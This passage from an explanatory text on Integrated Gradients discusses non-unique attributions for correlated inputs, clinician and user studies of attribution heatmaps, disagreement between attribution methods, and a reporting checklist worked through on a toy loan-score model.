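The attributions in both rows are exact and satisfy completeness. The straight path also stays within the data, because every point (2α, α) satisfies x₂ = 0.5x₁, so a more realistic path would not help. The attributions differ because the gradient measures the effect of changing x₁ while x₂ stays fixed, which never happens in the data. The disagreement grows without limit as γ increases. With γ = 100, IG gives (−100, 101), and the forecast is still 1.

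Training may not remove this freedom. When gradient descent trains a linear model without a penalty on large weights, it changes the weights only along the direction of the data line, so the part perpendicular to that line keeps its random starting value. Two training runs can therefore produce models with the same predictions but different attributions.

The study's remedy is to require equal attributions for any two models that agree on the data. But the model 0.5x₁, which ignores x₂, also makes the same predictions as f₁ on the data, so the two would have to receive the same attributions. The attributions could then no longer show which reading a model uses, which matters if a sensor fails. When x₁ wrongly reads 0 and x₂ is 1, f₁ still predicts 1, but f₃ predicts 1.5, and the attribution to x₁ in f₃ gives some warning of this.

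The study also requires a zero attribution for any input that adds nothing once the other inputs are known. In the main example, each reading determines the other, so this rule would give zero to both x₁ and x₂, leaving the forecast unexplained. The example shows that describing the model's formula can conflict with describing its behaviour on the data, but not that IG gets the formula wrong. The evidence comes from small formulas and synthetic readings, not from trained forecasters.

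The impossibility theorem relies on models that share an attribution but behave differently near the input, whereas the models here behave identically on all the data but have different attributions. This limits what a good score on a planted answer can confirm. IG ranked the atoms perfectly on one of WOMBAT's networks and failed on another with the same predictions. Someone with a trained network can't tell from its predictions which of the two it resembles, so to confirm an attribution this way, they would already have to know which features the network uses.

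## Whether attributions help people, and what to report

A heatmap is useful to a doctor if she makes better decisions with it than without it, even if it describes the network imperfectly. Researchers can test this by showing some people the network's prediction with attributions and others only the prediction.

### Heatmaps for diabetic eye disease

*Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019) reports such a trial for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes. Ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 retinal photographs from 1,612 patients on a five-level severity scale. They did so under three conditions, with the photograph alone, with a histogram of the network's predicted grades added, and with both the histogram and an IG heatmap added. The second condition makes it possible to distinguish the heatmap's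 benefit from the benefit of seeing the network's predictions.

The table gives the readers' sensitivity and specificity for moderate or worse disease. Sensitivity is the share of cases with such disease that they identified, and specificity is the share of all other cases that they correctly judged not to have it.

| Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph alone | 79.4% | 96.6% |
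| With predictions | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| With predictions and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

The predictions raised sensitivity by 8.1 percentage points, and the heatmap added only 1.2 more. The 95% confidence interval with the heatmap (84.9 to 92.5%) contains the one for the predictions alone (85.1 to 89.9%), so the trial gives little evidence that the heatmap helped. Specificity fell by 0.5 points with the predictions and by another 0.6 with the heatmap. Among 1,000 patients, 200 of them with moderate or worse disease, adding the heatmap would result in about two more detected cases and about five more false alarms.

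The trial also measured how often readers chose exactly the right grade. Predictions alone improved this accuracy (P < 0.001). Predictions with a heatmap improved it for patients with retinopathy (P < 0.001) but reduced it for patients without it (P = 0.006). Sayres and colleagues conclude that for most cases predictions with a heatmap were only as effective as predictions alone.

The way the maps were drawn may have contributed to the errors on healthy eyes. If software scales every map to its own largest value, attributions that add up to 0.01 can look as bright as attributions that add up to 0.9, and a reader could mistake a bright spot for a lesion. This is only a guess, because the trial did not compare different ways of drawing the maps. In *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) treat the drawing as a separate problem,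 propose fixes to naive visualisations and evaluate them in a user study.

The benefit of assistance also depended on expertise. Chief Healthcare Executive's *Google Finds that AI Can Improve Ophthalmologist's Accuracy* reports unassisted accuracy of 46.3% for general ophthalmologists and 62.3% for retina specialists, and 57.9% for the network. With assistance, the general ophthalmologists only matched the network, which they could have done by copying its grades. The assisted specialists were more accurate than both the network and unassisted specialists, so they must have done more than copy.

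Both kinds of assistance made readers more confident and slower. Readers sped up during the experiment, most sharply in the heatmap condition. Google Research's *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* presents the study as showing that explanations can increase doctors' accuracy and confidence, but the figures support this for the predictions and hardly for the heatmaps.

*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025) tested explanations from a network designed to be interpretable. For each grading task, clinicians saw 60 photographs, 20 from each of the three lowest grades. The researchers chose the photographs so that the network was wrong on 15 of them. A clinician who copied every answer would therefore have scored 75%. The reported gain in accuracy agrees with the older trial, but the gain in speed does not. IG appeared only in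 a technical comparison on a standard ResNet-50, so the study does not show whether IG heatmaps help clinicians.

### Finding an irrelevant cue

Engineers use attributions for a different purpose, to check whether a network relies on something irrelevant, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to have this fault by adding a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if, when they added the cue to images it had assigned to other classes, it reclassified more than 85% of them into that class.

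They then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only one of two groups about possible irrelevant cues. Participants saw either only the predictions or one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad maps; TCAV scores, which measure how much a class depends on a concept the user names; or the training images that most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

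| Participants saw | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for people who did not know about the cue. The table supports a slightly milder conclusion. Without a warning, SmoothGrad lowered the median rating of the faulty network from 4 to 3, a difference they mark as statistically significant. A rating of 3 means the participant was undecided, and an undecided engineer might investigate further.

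Only 51 of the participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. No participant saw IG maps.

Adebayo and colleagues did include IG in a separate test, which measured how closely each attribution map resembled an ideal map that marked only the cue, with 1 for identical maps. On hand X-rays, IG scored 0.67 for the network that relied on the tag, so it can help to confirm a visible cue that someone already suspects. But it also scored 0.46 for a network that ignored the tag, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network uses it. The tag's brightness may explain part of that 0.46, since IG multiplies the gradient by the change from a black baseline, but not all of it, because plain gradients scored 0.56 on the same test. For the blurred background, IG scored only 0.19 even when the network relied on the blur.

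An X-ray without the tag is even less informative. If the corner where the tag would be is black, IG with a black baseline assigns it zero attribution. The engineer has to explain the class associated with the tag, using an image that contains the tag. Once she suspects the tag, she can add it to other images and see whether the predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues identified their faulty networks this way.

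*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on this task. The two results are compatible, because a score can pick up differences between explanations that a person looking at them would miss.

Other user studies that Adebayo and colleagues cite also found limited benefits. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) found that showing people attributions was no more effective on image tasks than showing them the most similar training images. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images.

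### When methods disagree

People who use several attribution methods also have to decide what to do when the results differ. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements. The data scientists mostly compared the top features, their order and their signs. All but one said the values were not directly comparable between methods.

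Krishna and colleagues then measured agreement between six methods. One dataset was COMPAS, which describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features and labels each as high or low risk. IG agreed strongly with gradient times input there and disagreed strongly with the plain gradient. Some of that disagreement is expected, because the plain gradient measures a rate of change and IG measures a contribution.

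On photographs, the rank correlation between IG and SmoothGrad was 0.001 when every pixel counted as a feature. The correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP, which were applied to larger image regions, was 0.90. Krishna and colleagues do not report the median correlation below 0.5 that Sarpong and Commey attribute to them, and a single median would not show this variation.

In another study, 25 researchers and industry practitioners each compared five pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. For each pair of methods, Krishna and colleagues had chosen the defendant for whom the two rankings were most similar. Even so, participants said in 68% of cases that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When asked which explanation they would rely on, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, but gradient times input in only 7.0%.

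Their reasons had little to do with whether an explanation was faithful to the network. The most common reasons were that a method had a better theory or a more recent paper (33%), that an explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Among those who chose IG, 86% cited its paper. Intuition is especially risky when looking for faults, because a correct attribution map of a faulty network may look wrong.

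Krishna and colleagues also report that, of the 14 participants who said they encountered disagreements at work, 86% described either arbitrary rules for resolving them or no way to do so. Seven had personal rules, such as choosing a favourite method, and five did not know what to do. The other two proposed measuring faithfulness.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different methods give explanations that agree, with an adjustable level of disagreement. This could make the results less confusing, but agreement is not evidence of faithfulness, because two methods can agree when they share a mistake.

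When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend finding out why before drawing any conclusion. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing their baselines and definitions of an absent feature, and finally measuring each method's approximation error. On a ReLU network, computing IG exactly removes IG's approximation error. The methods can still disagree after all these checks without either being wrong, as exact IG and Shapley values do for min(x₁, x₂).

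### What to report

Sarpong and Commey turned these choices into a ten-item reporting checklist, published in July 2026. Items R1 to R3 cover what is being explained, R4 to R7 the method, and R8 to R10 the evidence. They offer it as a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that it leads readers to better conclusions.

The next table fills in Sarpong and Commey's checklist for the loan applicant's plan to reapply in a year. Her approval score is ReLU(−1.7 × age + income + 3). Rows marked "added" are not in the original checklist.

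| Item | Source | Entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question asked | Added | How would the plan change her score, and how does the change divide between age and income? |
| Model and output | R1 | One-ReLU network with invented weights; approval score for one applicant |
| Features and display | R2 | Age in years, income in thousands; signed values, no rescaling |
| Baseline | R3 | Her present situation, (20, 30) |
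| Meaning of an absent feature | R4 | The feature keeps its present value |
| Path | R5 | Straight line from (20, 30) to (21, 35) |
| Segment count | R5, adapted | Two, with a breakpoint at α ≈ 0.303 |
| Properties satisfied | R6 | Completeness, sensitivity, implementation invariance, linearity, symmetry |
| Exact or approximate | R7 | Exact up to rounding; no random sampling |
| Attributions | Added | Age −1.18, income 3.48 |
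| Completeness gap | Added | Zero up to rounding; the score rises by 2.30 |
| Response to changed weights | R8 | Both signs reverse in the example below |
| Stability check | R9 | Signs and ranking stay the same if planned income changes by 1 |
| Faithfulness test | R9 | Resetting each feature confirms the signs and ranking, but not the sizes |
| Known failure modes | R10 | Another path would divide the rise differently; the score is not a causal estimate of repayment |
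| Conclusion drawn | Added | The plan raises her score by 2.30; the higher income raises it and the extra year lowers it |

R5 covers the number of sampling steps, which the segment count replaces in an exact computation. R7 covers the approximation error but does not specify the completeness gap. The gap should have its own row because it can reveal a programming mistake even without sampling.

For R8, Sarpong and Commey accept a test with either random weights or shuffled training labels. Changing the weights to 0.8 for age and −0.5 for income, with the constant still 3, gives attributions of (0.8, −2.5). This shows that the attributions depend on the weights, although a proper test would use many random draws.

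R9 requires both a stability measure and a faithfulness measure. If she expects to earn 34 instead of 35, the attributions are −0.96 for age and 2.26 for income. At 36, they are −1.30 and 4.60. The sizes change considerably, but income still raises the score, age still lowers it, and income has the larger effect.

The faithfulness test starts from the planned situation and resets one feature at a time. Returning income to 30 lowers the score from 2.3 to 0, and returning age to 20 raises it to 4. Income therefore has an effect of 2.3 and age an effect of −1.7, compared with attributions of 3.48 and −1.18. The sizes differ because both features act through the same ReLU. If the applicant's pay rise fell through, her score would drop by 2.3, not by the 3.48 attributed to income.

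The first block of the checklist is meant to specify the question, but it has no item for stating the question in words. Writing the question down makes it easier to see whether the baseline fits. With a baseline of zero for both features, IG would attribute to them the difference between her planned score and the score of a newborn with no income, which is not what she asked about.

The checklist also has no item for evidence about users. Sarpong and Commey list user studies among the ways to evaluate attributions, but warn that these studies are expensive and often have low statistical power. Anyone who claims that an attribution helps users should at least report who the users were, what task they performed and how well they performed it with the prediction alone.
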